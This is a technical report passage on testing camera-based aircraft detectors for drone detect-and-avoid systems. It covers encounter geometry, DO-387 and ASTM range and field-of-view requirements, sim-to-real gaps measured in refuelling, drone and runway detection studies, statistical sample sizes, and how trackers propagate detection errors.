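A near miss looks almost the same as a collision course. If the intruder will pass 100 metres to one side, its bearing moves from about 3 degrees off the line of approach at 2 km to about 6 degrees at 1 km. On the assumed camera, this is 28 pixels in nearly 8 seconds, or under 4 pixels per second. A one-degree change in the ownship's pitch moves the whole scene by about 10 pixels.

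This makes motion a poor cue for the most dangerous aircraft. Martin, Riseley and Ford (2021), in *A Dataset of Stationary, Fixed-wing Aircraft on a Collision Course*, warn that methods which subtract one frame from the next would probably fail on such an aircraft, as would networks trained on moving targets. They could not safely fly two aircraft at each other, so they put a camera on a tripod under the approach path at Archerfield Airport in Australia and filmed a twin-engined Partenavia P68 flying towards it and passing overhead. The dataset contains 55,521 images in 15 sequences, eight of which also show other aircraft.

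The distant aircraft appeared as a dark dot in some sequences and a bright dot in others, and sometimes changed between the two during the approach. In haze, the landing lights could be visible before the aircraft itself. A conventional detector that accumulates evidence over many frames found the aircraft at an average of 1,635 metres in the seven single-aircraft sequences. Martin and colleagues set its threshold just high enough to avoid false alarms in these recordings, so the range would probably be shorter on new ones. The camera was also stationary and pointed up at the sky, so the recordings contain neither ownship vibration nor ground clutter.

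A YOLO detector that examines one image at a time does not rely on motion, so it can still detect an aircraft that stays at a constant bearing. But it cannot add up weak evidence from successive frames, which is how the conventional detector finds an aircraft only a few pixels across. Later software can combine YOLO's boxes over time, but only if the network has already detected the aircraft in individual frames.

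### Uniform placement in training images

Both Stanford training sets spread intruders uniformly across the camera's view, but real conflicts are concentrated near the horizon. In the Corso encounters, for example, the altitudes differ by at most 50 metres at closest approach and the vertical rates start close to zero. An intruder 1 km away is therefore within about 3 degrees of level. In an image spanning 60 degrees vertically, only about one in six uniformly placed intruders is within 5 degrees of the horizontal centre line.

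Placing aircraft uniformly across the frame keeps the network from learning that they appear in only one part of it. It also allows for banking and pitching of the ownship, which move the horizon within the image. But if the detector is worse near the horizon than elsewhere, test recall averaged over the whole frame will not show it.

Kapoor and colleagues' tests of ViSafe give good reason to look for a difference between intruders above and below the horizon. They ran 6,000 simulated encounters with the intruder above the horizon and 6,000 with it below. With ViSafe active, the aircraft came unsafely close in 10% of encounters above the horizon and 91% below it. In the flights that they sorted the same way, this happened in none of six above the horizon and four of six below. Six flights per group are too few for a reliable rate, but the difference is in the same direction as in the simulations.

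AVOIDDS has nearly equal numbers of intruders above and below the ownship's altitude, 35,952 and 36,048, so it covers aircraft seen against the ground. It lacks a sequence of images in which an intruder grows from one pixel to twenty at a fixed place in the frame. The closed-loop encounters provide such sequences, but only for a narrow set of approaches.

### Approaches that the tests left out

Relative heading is the angle between the two aircraft's directions of flight, where 180 degrees is head-on and 0 is the same direction. Corso and colleagues limited it to between 120 and 240 degrees, expecting this to keep the intruder almost always in view. Smyers and colleagues used 100 to 260 degrees for a similar reason. They ran 8,640 encounters, 30 for every combination of cloud, region, time of day and aircraft type, so their tests cover these conditions far more thoroughly than they cover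 geometry.

The bearing β of a collision-course intruder, measured from the ownship's nose, follows from the relative heading θ and the two speeds:

tan β = v_int · sin θ / (v_own − v_int · cos θ)

At equal speeds this reduces to β = 90° − θ/2, so a relative heading of 120 degrees puts the intruder 30 degrees off the nose, and 100 degrees puts it 40 degrees off. A 60-degree camera covers only 30 degrees to each side, so at equal speeds the intruder would be outside its view for a quarter of the AVOIDDS headings. Either the simulated camera has a wider view, or some of the NMACs in the AVOIDDS results involve aircraft that the detector had little chance to detect.

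The excluded headings are common in real traffic. Aircraft flying towards each other meet more often than aircraft flying in the same direction, because they close faster. If all headings are equally likely and speeds are equal, the Corso range contains only half of all conflicts and the AVOIDDS range 64%, even after allowing for the faster closing speeds. The rest are crossing and overtaking conflicts.

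Both Stanford models give the two aircraft similar speeds, but a slow drone would have faster intruders out of view at a wider range of relative headings. If the drone flies at 40 knots and the intruder at 170, the intruder is 50 degrees off the nose at a relative heading of 120 degrees, 77 degrees off at 90, and 107 degrees off, behind the wing, at 60. A limit on relative heading that keeps the intruder in view for two Cessnas would not do so for this drone.

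A forward camera can see a slower aircraft that the ownship is overtaking, but only from behind. Neither Stanford model includes overtaking, but Kapoor and colleagues tested it along with head-on and crossing approaches. In simulation, ViSafe's risk ratio was 0.44 for overtaking, 0.52 for crossing and 0.55 for head-on. In the crossing test, the ownship flew at 10 metres per second and the intruder at 5, so by the formula the intruder was about 27 degrees off the nose if the drone faced its direction of travel. None of these tests therefore needed the outer part of the 220-degree view, and none had an intruder approaching from behind.

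### What the standards require

RTCA, a US body that develops performance standards for avionics, covers the whole DAA function in DO-365, whose current edition, DO-365C, was issued in September 2022. Unmanned Airspace's *RTCA updates UAS DAA safety standards* reports the release of an amendment, Change 1, which mainly concerns radar. RTCA's *Terms of Reference* (2026) projects the next edition, DO-365D, for December 2026. The camera standard, DO-387, is RTCA's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards (MOPS) for Electro-Optical/Infrared (EO/IR) Sensor Systems* (2021). It is still active, and the 2026 work plan lists no revision. DO-387 does not apply to small drones below 400 feet or to the visual traffic pattern around an airfield, where see and avoid matters a great deal.

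*Detect-and-Avoid Surveillance Range Requirements for Electro-Optical/Infra-Red Sensors* (Wu and Jack, 2021) explains why DO-387 requires the sensor to cover 110 degrees to each side of the nose and 15 degrees above and below the flight path. RTCA's committee took both angles from its radar standard. Aircraft approaching from farther behind must give way to the drone, and few should approach from steeply above or below because the standard assumes the drone flies like an aeroplane, at 40 knots or more. The right-of-way assumption is weaker for a small drone because a pilot behind may not see it.

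The sensor must also report the intruder by the time it is a set distance away. This distance, the declaration range, depends on the intruder's size and bearing. The table lists the ranges in kilometres, converted from Wu and Jack's values in nautical miles.

| Intruder (example, top speed) | 0 to 30° | 30 to 60° | 60 to 90° | 90 to 110° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (glider, 100 knots) | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 3.3 |
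| Medium (Cessna 172, 130 knots) | 5.2 | 4.8 | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| Large (Beechcraft B200, 170 knots) | 6.3 | 5.9 | 5.5 | 5.2 |

To derive these ranges, Wu and Jack simulated collision courses and found the last moment when a turn would still keep the intruder at least 2,200 feet away horizontally or 450 feet vertically. They then moved both aircraft back along their paths by 25 seconds of flight. For a Cessna approaching a 110-knot drone head-on, this gave a range of 5.4 km, of which the 25 seconds account for 3.1 km. Camera specialists found the forward ranges hard to achieve with existing sensors, so the committee shortened them slightly and lengthened the side ranges.

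The 25 seconds mostly give a remote pilot time to agree the manoeuvre with air traffic control. Earlier simulations and flight tests showed that pilots could keep the aircraft apart with less warning, but the FAA considered a range unacceptable if it left no time for coordination. There is a case for a shorter range when the system manoeuvres automatically, and Wu and Jack expect that involving controllers less could lower the requirement. But even without the 25 seconds, the required range in the Cessna example would be 2.3 km.

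The Stanford simulations can work at much shorter ranges because success only requires preventing an NMAC. In the Corso system, a climb at 8 metres per second gains 50 metres in about 6 seconds, during which two aircraft closing at 100 metres per second cover a little over 600 metres. A system can therefore succeed in those simulations and still fail DO-387 by a wide margin.

A single forward camera with a 60-degree view covers too little of the required 220 degrees, and its range is also too short. Wu and Jack simulated about 80,000 encounters between planned drone flights and real radar tracks, and recorded the bearing at which each alert began. They found that 44% of alerts began within 30 degrees of the nose, 30% between 30 and 60 degrees, 17% between 60 and 90, and 9% between 90 and 110. The camera covers only the first 30 degrees on each side, so it would have fewer than half of these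 intruders in view when the alert was due. The share within 30 degrees falls from 51% for small, slow intruders to 37% for large, fast ones, as the bearing formula predicts.

At the required 5.2 km, a Cessna is 1.2 pixels wide in a 640-pixel input. With a 4K camera and tiling, it would be about 7 pixels wide, which is roughly what AirTrack seems to need. Cameras might therefore be able to meet the requirement, but not if the software shrinks a wide picture to 640 pixels.

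The 2020 edition of ASTM F3442, *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements*, which covers smaller drones, sets performance limits for the whole system instead of prescribing a type of sensor or system layout. The limits are risk ratios, one for NMACs and one for coming within 2,000 feet horizontally and 250 feet vertically of another aircraft. The sensor range needed therefore depends on how quickly the drone can move out of the way. Ghosh found that his detector could meet the 2020 requirements for drones that cruise at 60 to 90 knots or more, turn at 21 to 31 degrees per second or more and climb at 250 to 500 feet per minute or more. Those turn rates are at least three times the 7 degrees per second that Wu and Jack assumed. The current edition of F3442 dates from March 2025.

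### Dividing the encounter space into cells

A developer can look for gaps by dividing the space around the ownship into cells of bearing, elevation and range, and counting what falls into each. The limits should come from the standard and the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which the detector is meant to work. Wu and Jack's four bearing bands on each side of the nose, three elevation bands and six range bands would make 144 cells, or 432 with three sizes of intruder.

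The developer needs to count training images, test images and closed-loop encounters separately, because a cell can be full in one set and empty in another. The developer also needs to distinguish cells outside the cameras' view from cells within view that nobody has tested, because more test images can fill the untested cells but covering those outside the view requires another camera.

By this check, AVOIDDS has almost no images at long range. Its distance distribution implies that no test image shows an intruder beyond 4.4 km, the distance at which DO-387 requires a sensor to report a glider ahead. For bearing, a developer could reasonably count images from a forward camera as partial coverage for a side camera with the same lens, since AVOIDDS shows intruders from all angles. However, a side camera may have a wing in its view and more motion blur from passing scenery.

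Each cell also needs enough trials. If a detector finds the intruder in all of n independent trials, the developer can be 95% confident that its true recall in that cell is at least 0.05^(1/n). Supporting a recall of 0.90 requires 29 trials without a miss, and supporting 0.99 requires 299. Across 432 cells, the totals are about 12,500 and 129,000 trials. The required recall can be lower in distant cells, where the system has several more chances to find the aircraft.

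Successive frames of one approach show nearly the same picture because the bearing hardly changes, so they are not independent trials. The 55,521 images that Martin and colleagues collected come from 15 approaches to one camera position, and for this purpose they are much closer to 15 trials than to 55,521.

The results should be broken down in the same way as the counts. In the simulations by Wu and Jack, the pilot had 14 seconds or less to coordinate with air traffic control, or got no alert for that purpose, in 32% of alerted encounters. Between 90 and 110 degrees the figure was about 52%, but these encounters are only 9% of the total, so they barely affect the average.

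Simulation can fill most cells of a coverage table. The 2020 edition of the ASTM standard allows it where physical tests are impractical, provided that the developer supports it with a sample of physical test data. The table should therefore show which cells include data from real flights as well as simulated ones. ASTM also publishes a guide to test methods and data collection for showing compliance.

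Each added condition multiplies the number of cells, so a developer has to choose conditions carefully. Splitting each cell by background (sky or ground) would double the number of cells from 432 to 864. This split seems worthwhile given the ViSafe results, because without it a table of bearing, elevation and range could average a 10% failure rate with a 91% one.

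## The gap between simulated and real images

Smyers and colleagues tested their detectors only on X-Plane images. They describe the simulator as photorealistic but did not measure the gap between simulated and real images, which they say needs further work. The baseline's recall of 0.907 is therefore not a direct estimate of what share of aircraft it would detect through a real camera.

As of October 2026, there seems to be no published test of an X-Plane-trained aircraft detector on real flight video. Kapoor and colleagues cite AVOIDDS but flew a different detector, AirTrack. Amazon Prime Air has released more than 3.3 million labelled images of aeroplanes, helicopters, drones and other flying objects that could be used for such a test, and Ghosh trained a detector on them directly. A test of the AVOIDDS detectors on the Amazon images would need to compare aircraft of the same size in pixels.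 AVOIDDS contains few aircraft beyond 1 km, so a poor score on distant real aircraft might be due to their distance rather than to X-Plane's rendering.

The closest measurements of this gap are for other objects: tanker aircraft, small drones, runways and road vehicles. The results range from almost no loss of performance on real images to missing nearly four in five objects.

### Two ways to define the gap

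*Investigating the Sim-to-Real Generalizability of Deep Learning Object Detection Models* (2024), a study of aerial refuelling from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), gives two definitions. Call the detector trained on simulated images S and the one trained on real images R. Then

Gap 1 = score of R on real images − score of S on real images

Gap 2 = score of S on simulated images − score of S on real images

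Gap 1 is the performance a developer loses by training a detector on simulated images instead of real ones. Calculating it requires a real training set, which is usually much smaller than the simulated one, so the comparison is rarely fair. Gap 2 is the drop in a single detector's performance from a simulated test set to a real one. Calculating it doesn't require a real training set, but the result also depends on how difficult the two test sets are. If the real images contain more distant aircraft, Gap 2 grows even if the rendering is perfect.

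A detector can have a small gap and still perform poorly. Some of the weaker detectors in the refuelling study did better on real images than on simulated ones, but they did badly on both. An authority would mainly want to know the score on real images, which appears in both formulas.

### Appearance, content and labels

Simulators draw clean surfaces through a simplified atmosphere, while real cameras add lens blur, sensor noise, exposure errors and compression. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on detectors that have to work on unfamiliar kinds of image, cites evidence that synthetic images vary less than real ones in their finest detail, probably because their textures are simpler. A network can also learn to rely on rendering quirks that real images do not have, such as the way the renderer draws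 the edge of a wing.

A detector trained on images from one renderer can do poorly on images from another. In *LARD 2.0*, Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) generated runway images from the same list of camera positions in five sources: X-Plane, Microsoft's Flight Simulator, and three sources of satellite imagery. They trained eleven YOLOv11 detectors with the same settings on different combinations of these sources. The detector trained only on X-Plane did well on X-Plane images of airports it had not seen, but poorly on images from all four other sources. Bougacha and colleagues suggest that it had overfitted to X-Plane's runway models and textures. They tested only on simulated images, so their results don't show how the detectors would perform on real ones. However, the Stanford detectors also learned from X-Plane alone and may have the same weakness.

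The second difference is content, meaning which objects and backgrounds appear. In *Quantifying the Simulation-Reality Gap for Deep Learning-Based Drone Detection*, Dieter, Weinmann and colleagues (2023) trained a drone detector on images from a game engine and tested it on five sets of real images. In one set, nearly all the false detections came from a single traffic sign, and in another from a single car. The simulated scenes had no traffic signs, so the network had never learned to ignore them. A surveillance camera records the same few background objects all day, whereas a camera on an aircraft passes over thousands. AVOIDDS has no birds and no images without an intruder, so a detector trained on it has little chance to learn what to ignore.

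Labels also differ between simulated and real images. A simulator calculates a box from the aircraft's geometry, including wingtips too faint to see, while a person draws a box around what is visible. Real labels can also come from navigation data, as with the runway images of Chigot and colleagues, in which case they contain position errors. Bougacha and colleagues found that the same coordinates could fall in slightly different places in different simulators. An error of a few metres at a runway corner made a label unusable, so they calibrated each source separately. If the training and test labels follow different rules, a detector's score can fall even when it finds every object.

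### Why distant aircraft are more exposed

Seen from the front, a Cessna 1 km away covers about 6 by 1.5 pixels of the 640-pixel network input assumed earlier. At 100 metres it covers about 60 by 15 pixels. The table compares how the same small changes affect the aircraft's image at each distance.

| Change or measure | 6 by 1.5 pixels | 60 by 15 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast left after blur spreads the aircraft by 1 pixel on every side | 32% | 85% |
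| Reduction in random noise from averaging over the aircraft | 3 times | 30 times |
| IoU if a person draws the box 1 pixel too large on every side | 0.32 | 0.85 |
| Share of the whole image | 0.002% | 0.2% |

At 100 metres, blur softens the aircraft's outline but leaves the wings, fuselage and tail recognisable. At 1 km, every pixel of the aircraft is at or next to an edge, so blur affects all of it. The label error alone would make a correct detection count as a miss under the usual IoU requirement of 0.5.

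Haze affects distant aircraft most. By the standard formula, an aircraft's contrast against the sky at the horizon falls with range R as

C = C₀ · e^(−3.9 R / V)

where C₀ is its contrast up close and V is the visibility. With a visibility of 10 km, about 68% of the contrast remains at 1 km and 13% at 5.2 km, the range at which DO-387 requires a sensor to report a Cessna ahead. A simulator with air that is slightly too clear would therefore make the longest detections look much easier than they are.

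Compression can do similar damage. JPEG divides an image into 8×8-pixel blocks and discards some of the fine detail in each. A distant aircraft can fit entirely inside one block.

### Measured gaps for tankers, drones and runways

For the refuelling study, the DLR researchers trained 12 detectors, none from the YOLO family, on about 10,500 simulated images. They trained each detector with 12 combinations of settings, for a total of 144 runs, and tested the trained detectors on 4,969 real images from a camera on the receiving aircraft. The best detectors had an mAP50:95 of 90.7 on simulated images and 80.9 on real ones, so Gap 2 was 9.8 points.

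Refuelling is a favourable case for training on simulated images. The aircraft fly high, with little clutter behind them, and the researchers matched the simulated camera's resolution and field of view to those of the real one. They trained the detectors only on simulated images, but used 518 real images to decide which version of each detector to keep.

Dieter and colleagues' drone detector had a harder task and did much worse. Its mAP50 was 0.877 on simulated images, but its mAP was between 0.43 and 0.66 on four of the five real sets and extremely low on the fifth. It missed 34% of the drones in one real set and 79% in the fifth. Its confidence scores for the drones it did find averaged between 0.77 and 0.86, so a tester who looked only at those detections might have thought it was working well.

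A detector trained on real images can also do poorly on other real images. Dieter and colleagues trained another detector on two of the real sets. It missed under 1% of the drones in images like those it had learned from, but 20% when the light and weather changed and 32% in the fifth set, where the camera had moved slightly.

Chigot and colleagues studied runway detection with Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions of the image and then classifies them. They had 1,000 real daytime images from 19 airports and made 10,000 simulated images of 199 airports. For testing, they used 200 real daytime and 200 real night images from eight other airports. The table gives the average precision, calculated the same way as mAP50:95.

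| Training images | Real day images | Real night images |
|---|---|---|
| Real day only | 58.6 | 15.2 |
| Simulated day only | 59.0 | not reported |
| Simulated day and night | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| Real day + simulated day | 65.3 | not reported |
| Real day + simulated day and night | 66.8 | 43.4 |

There was no daytime gap by the first definition, since the detector trained on simulated images did as well as the one trained on real images. But the simulated-image detector had ten times as many training images, from ten times as many airports. It had also started from a network trained on ordinary photographs, which Chigot and colleagues think may explain its good result. The inaccurate labels on the real training images could have worsened the performance of the detector trained on them.

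The night result is the best evidence here for simulation. The detector trained on real daytime images almost failed at night, and simulated night images nearly tripled its score. Nobody trained a detector on real night images for comparison, so the size of the gap between simulated and real images at night is unknown. The result also may not carry over to aircraft, because a runway stays still and has standard markings and a standard layout of lights at night, while an intruder can be any shape and appear at any angle.

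*LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2025) offers a cleaner test of the gap. This runway data set has 14,433 synthetic training images made with Google Earth Studio and 103 real video frames labelled by hand. Some of the real frames show five runways that also appear in the synthetic training images. Because the location is the same in training and testing, a drop in performance on these frames is more likely to come from differences between synthetic and real images. However, Ducoffe and colleagues do not report any detector scores, so they do not measure the gap. They also point out that Google does not disclose how it processes its satellite images, and that this processing could introduce biases.

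### Remedies and their measured gains

**Domain randomization** varies the lighting, textures, backgrounds and object poses in simulated images so widely that real images should fall within the range. According to Hofmeijer and colleagues, several studies found that increasing variation helped more than increasing realism. Lenhard, Franke and colleagues (2024) used a game engine to build SynDroneVision, a drone-detection data set with varied backgrounds, lighting conditions and drone models.

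Among the aviation studies, the comparison by Bougacha and colleagues comes closest to testing randomization. Their detector trained on all five sources had the best average score, and detectors trained on any four came closer to it than those trained on one. This supports using several simulators, but they tested the detectors only on simulated images. Added variety can also lower performance. When Chigot and colleagues replaced half of their simulated day images with night ones, the detector trained only on simulated images scored 1.5 points lower on day images. Hofmeijer and colleagues conclude that randomization cannot assure good performance in use, because developers cannot foresee every variation that matters.

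**Mixing real images into the training set** raised Chigot and colleagues' daytime scores by 6 to 9 points over simulated images alone. Night scores barely changed (43.4 against 43.2), because all the real images showed daytime scenes. Real images seem to help mainly in the conditions they cover. In the drone study, most of the benefit came from the first few real images. Performance levelled off once real images made up about 10% of the training set, though at very different levels for different test sets.

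Fine-tuning means training a model on simulated images and then on real ones. Dieter and colleagues fine-tuned their drone detector on small portions of two real datasets. Using 5% or less of the real data raised mAP by 40 to 50 percentage points on three of the five datasets. Using 1% removed 77% of the false detections on the two datasets that supplied the images.

Those gains probably overstate how much fine-tuning would help in a new place. Two of the three sets that improved most had supplied the fine-tuning images, and the third had the same camera position and drone model as one of those two sets. On the fifth set, the share of missed drones hardly changed. An aircraft rarely encounters the same scene twice, so an aviation developer should expect gains closer to those on the unfamiliar sets.

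It is not clear why so few real images help so much. Hofmeijer and colleagues suggest that the real images correct shortcuts the network has learned from the renderer. They cite a study in which detectors trained on real images differed from those trained on synthetic images mainly in their later layers, where the network combines simple features into objects. If that finding applies here, a few real images could change how the network combines features without teaching it new ones.

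Dieter and colleagues also tried adding the troublesome traffic sign to the simulated scene and training the detector further on new images from it. On the set with the sign, the share of false detections fell by 44 percentage points, but the detector missed more drones. Fine-tuning on data with only 0.5% real images then doubled its mAP and cut the share of missed drones by more than 50 percentage points, while false detections stayed low. A DAA developer could likewise simulate the objects that cause false alerts in test flights, although each round fixes only objects already encountered.

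**Image translation** uses a generative network to make simulated images look real. None of the runway, drone or refuelling studies measured its benefit. Chigot and colleagues chose a simulator over generative models because such models need many real images and do not produce labels. A network that restyles the whole image could also erase or reshape an aircraft 6 pixels wide. If it erased the aircraft, the label would mark empty sky.

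**Domain adaptation** changes the training procedure instead of the images. Chigot and colleagues used a method called CARE, which adds a second term to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = detection loss + 0.1 × alignment loss

The alignment loss is large when the network represents simulated and real runways differently, so training pushes the two representations closer together. When the simulated set included night images, CARE scored 67.5 by day and 43.8 at night, compared with 66.8 and 43.4 for simple mixing. Without night images, CARE scored 63.7 by day, below the 65.3 for mixing. Because the test images came from only eight airports, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

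Distant aircraft would be difficult for some of these methods. Hofmeijer and colleagues report that methods that align whole images mostly align the background, because objects take up little of the picture. CARE avoids this by aligning the objects, but an object of about 9 pixels gives it little to align.

### How many real images would support a claim

Suppose a developer wants to show that a detector has a recall of 0.90 on real images, to within 3 percentage points at 95% confidence. The standard formula for the number of independent images is

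n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the recall and d is the margin. This gives about 385 images of aircraft. A margin of 1 percentage point would take about 3,460.

Images from the same flight are not independent, however. If each flight supplies m images, and results within a flight have a correlation of ρ, then n images are worth only

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The next table applies this to three of the real test sets. It assumes groups of equal size and a correlation of 0.5, which is a guess for illustration.

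| Real test set | Images | Groups | Equivalent independent images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuelling study | 4,969 | 4 approaches | 8 |
| Chigot and colleagues, daytime | 200 | 8 airports | 15 |
| LARD | 103 | 38 runways | 56 |

Under this assumption, the smallest set provides the most evidence because its images come from the most places. A developer would therefore need about 385 separate encounters, not 385 images, for each condition with its own recall claim.

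How the developer chooses the encounters matters as much as their number. The developer should sample them at random from the conditions in the operational design domain, or fill a quota for each condition, rather than use whichever days were convenient for flying. The camera, lens and image processing should be the same as in the final product. Nobody should use the test images to train the detector, set its confidence threshold or choose between versions. A satellite positioning receiver on the intruder can record where it was, but a person should also check whether the aircraft is visible in the images.

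The sample also needs long stretches of flight with no intruder. If the detector raises no false alerts in T hours, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/T per hour. To support a claim of less than one false alert per 10 hours, the detector would have to run for about 30 hours of flight without a false alert.

Simulation could reduce the number of real encounters needed if the developer can show that simulated results predict real ones. The developer would recreate each real encounter in the simulator from the flight log and run the detector on both versions. If the developer also runs a very large number of additional simulated encounters, the required number of real encounters is multiplied by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the real and simulated results. A correlation of 0.9 would reduce 385 encounters to about 73, but a correlation of 0.5 would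 reduce them only to about 289, which hardly justifies the extra work. The Stanford studies have no real images from which to calculate r.

### Ranking detectors and finding failures in simulation

Even if scores on simulated images are too high, they might still show which of two detectors is better. The refuelling study gives some support for this. Among the 115 training runs that produced a usable detector, those that scored higher on simulated images generally scored higher on real ones too. On real images, the detector that scored highest in simulation was less than 1 point behind the best.

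The order could reverse further down the list. The table shows the best run for three versions of Faster R-CNN, which differ in the network that extracts image features. The VGG-16 scores are calculated from the published gaps.

| Feature extractor | Simulated mAP | Real mAP | Gap 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 90.7 | 80.9 | 9.8 |
| VGG-16 | about 88.5 | about 70.5 | 18.0 |
| MobileNetV3 | 77.9 | 77.2 | 0.7 |

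VGG-16 scores more than 10 points higher than MobileNetV3 on simulated images but nearly 7 points lower on real ones, so a developer choosing between them from simulated scores would pick the wrong detector for real images. MobileNetV3 is also the smallest of the networks, which would make it attractive for a small drone.

The same thing could happen with the detectors that other researchers have compared on AVOIDDS. DETR had the highest recall there, but Hofmeijer and colleagues cite a study in which it did comparatively badly on unfamiliar kinds of image, so its lead over the YOLO detectors might not hold on real images.

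Simulated scores are especially misleading for comparing detectors with different training data. When Dieter and colleagues fine-tuned their drone detector on real images, its scores on real images rose, but its score fell sharply on simulated images like those it was first trained on. Their detector trained only on real images had an mAP close to zero on the same simulated set, while the scores of detectors trained on a mixture of simulated and real images hardly changed. A developer who ranked the detectors by that set would have rejected the fine-tuned and real-only detectors but not the ones trained on the mixture.

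Simulation may be better at showing how one detector responds to different conditions. Fokkinga, te Hofsté and colleagues (2024), in *The validation of simulation for testing deep learning-based object recognition*, ran two YOLOv8 detectors on real road scenes and simulated copies of them. They found that simulation can approximate real performance, but that this is hard to confirm without real data. They removed vehicles less than 15 pixels wide or tall from the simulated copies of one data set to match the real labels. A Cessna seen from the front is less than 15 pixels tall beyond about 100 metres on the assumed network input, so this finding may not extend to distant aircraft.

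Fokkinga and colleagues also describe detectors that performed best in clear weather on SHIFT, a large simulated driving data set, but best under overcast skies on comparable real images. The AVOIDDS detectors performed worse in clear air than under most kinds of cloud, and without real images nobody can tell whether this pattern comes from aircraft detection itself or from X-Plane.

The case for simulation is stronger when the aim is to find failures. A tester can change one factor, such as the height of the Sun, and keep everything else the same, which is impossible in flight. If the detector then misses aircraft, the tester has a specific weakness to check with real images. A test that finds no failures is much weaker evidence, because simulated tests can only reveal failures caused by things that someone has put into the simulator. Dieter and colleagues' simulated tests could not have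 exposed the problem with the traffic sign until they added the sign to their scenes.

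## How detection errors reach the avoidance decision

Whether a detection error leads to a collision depends partly on the software between the detector and the flight controls. The detector may find a missed aircraft in the next image, and a false box may disappear before the controller acts on it. Other errors reach the controller unchanged, and some get larger before they reach it.

### What a tracker does with errors

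Most DAA designs put a tracker after the detector. The tracker links boxes that belong to the same aircraft across successive images and estimates the aircraft's motion. It usually uses a Kalman filter, which predicts the aircraft's next position and corrects the prediction with each new measurement, giving noisy measurements less weight. According to Katz and colleagues, TCAS uses a single best estimate of the intruder's state and issues no advisory if the track is very uncertain. ACAS X takes the uncertainty into account when it chooses an advisory.

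The Stanford simulations have no tracker, and the controller responds to each image separately. Corso and colleagues call this a limitation of their method. The table compares the two arrangements.

| Detection error | Stanford simulations (no tracker) | System with a tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Miss in one image | The controller treats the sky as empty for that time step | The filter predicts the aircraft's position across the gap |
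| Late first detection | Less time to manoeuvre | Less time to manoeuvre, and fewer images for estimating speed |
| Flickering detection | Advisories can stop and start | The filter bridges short gaps, but a long gap ends the track and its history |
| False alarm | One box is enough to trigger an interrogation | Isolated false boxes mostly drop out, but a persistent one becomes a track |
| Misplaced or wrongly sized box | No effect, because interrogation supplies the intruder's state | Wrong range, closing speed and predicted miss distance |

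In *AirTrack*, Ghosh, Patrikar and colleagues (2022) measured several of these errors on real images. They trained a YOLOv5 network on Amazon's aircraft images, used SORT, a standard tracker, to link its boxes, and compared the result with AirTrack, their own detector and tracker.

| Measure | YOLOv5 with SORT | AirTrack |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.844 | 0.992 |
| Recall | 0.333 | 0.463 |
| Share of encounters tracked in time | 0.887 | 0.964 |
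| False boxes per image | 0.099 | 0.002 |
| Identity switches per image | 0.087 | 0.001 |

"In time" means that the system tracked the intruder consistently for at least 3 seconds before it came within 2,000 feet (610 metres). With YOLOv5, the system did this in 89% of encounters, even though the detector found the aircraft in only a third of the images. This is possible because many of the images show distant aircraft, and the detector had more chances to find them as they came closer.

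An identity switch occurs when the tracker mistakes an aircraft it is already following for a new one. It then loses the track's history and has to estimate the speed again. At the Amazon set's 10 images per second, the YOLOv5 system would switch identities nearly once a second. SORT matches boxes by their overlap, and a shift of a few pixels can leave two tiny boxes with no overlap. AirTrack predicts how far the aircraft has moved between images and matches the centres instead.

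The comparison may understate YOLOv5's performance. Ghosh and colleagues used a confidence threshold of 0.5, and a lower threshold would have raised its recall. They also do not say whether they shrank the images for YOLOv5, while AirTrack received them at full resolution.

### Three chances to detect an intruder

Suppose two aircraft approach head-on at the same altitude, closing at 100 metres per second. The ownship climbs at 8 metres per second and needs 50 metres of vertical separation, as in the encounters of Corso and colleagues. The climb takes 6.25 seconds, and in that time the aircraft close by 625 metres. If the camera takes one image per second, at 900, 800, 700 and 600 metres, the last useful detection is at 700 metres, because a climb that starts at 600 metres gains only 48 metres before the aircraft meet.

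Suppose the detector's chance of finding the intruder is 0.55 at 900 metres, 0.60 at 800 and 0.65 at 700. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing it all three times is

0.45 × 0.40 × 0.35 = 0.063

or about 6%. Now suppose that haze decides all three results. In the haziest 35% of encounters, the detector fails at 700 metres. It also fails at 800 and 900 metres in the same encounters, because the aircraft is smaller and fainter there. The chance of missing it all three times is then 35%. Recall at each distance is the same in both cases, so a test on separate images could not tell them apart.

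Real misses within an encounter will be partly correlated. Sensor noise changes from one image to the next, but haze and the aircraft's colour and shape persist for the whole encounter. On a collision course, the intruder also stays in nearly the same part of the image. A tester can measure this correlation by recording the sequence of hits and misses in each encounter instead of pooling all the images.

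A tracker that waits for a second detection before it reports an aircraft changes the result.

| Rule | Failure rate, independent misses | Failure rate, one lasting cause |
|---|---|---|
| Act on the first detection | 6% | 35% |
| Wait for two detections | 35% | 40% |

Waiting for repeated detections before acting loses a lot of time if the detector misses the aircraft at random from frame to frame, but little if it sees the aircraft either steadily or not at all. A developer therefore needs to know how misses are correlated across frames before choosing the rule for when to act.

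Some of the example's simplifications make avoidance look harder than it would be. Images from beyond 900 metres, which the example leaves out, would give the detector extra chances. If the intruder was already going to pass 30 metres above or below, the ownship would need only 20 metres more separation, and a detection at 250 metres would be soon enough. Other simplifications make avoidance look too easy. The ownship cannot reach its full climb rate at once. If it accelerates at 2.5 metres per second squared, it loses 1.6 seconds, and the last useful detection is 160 metres farther away. TCAS also allows a pilot 5 seconds to respond, and including that delay would add another 500 metres.

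### From box errors to range errors

With one camera and a known wingspan W, rearranging the earlier width formula gives the range from the box width w and the focal length f:

R = f · W / w

A small percentage error in the width therefore gives about the same percentage error in range. On the 60-degree, 640-pixel camera assumed earlier, a Cessna with a 6-pixel box is at 1,016 metres. A box one pixel too narrow gives an estimate of 1,219 metres, and a box one pixel too wide gives 871 metres, so the error is about a sixth.

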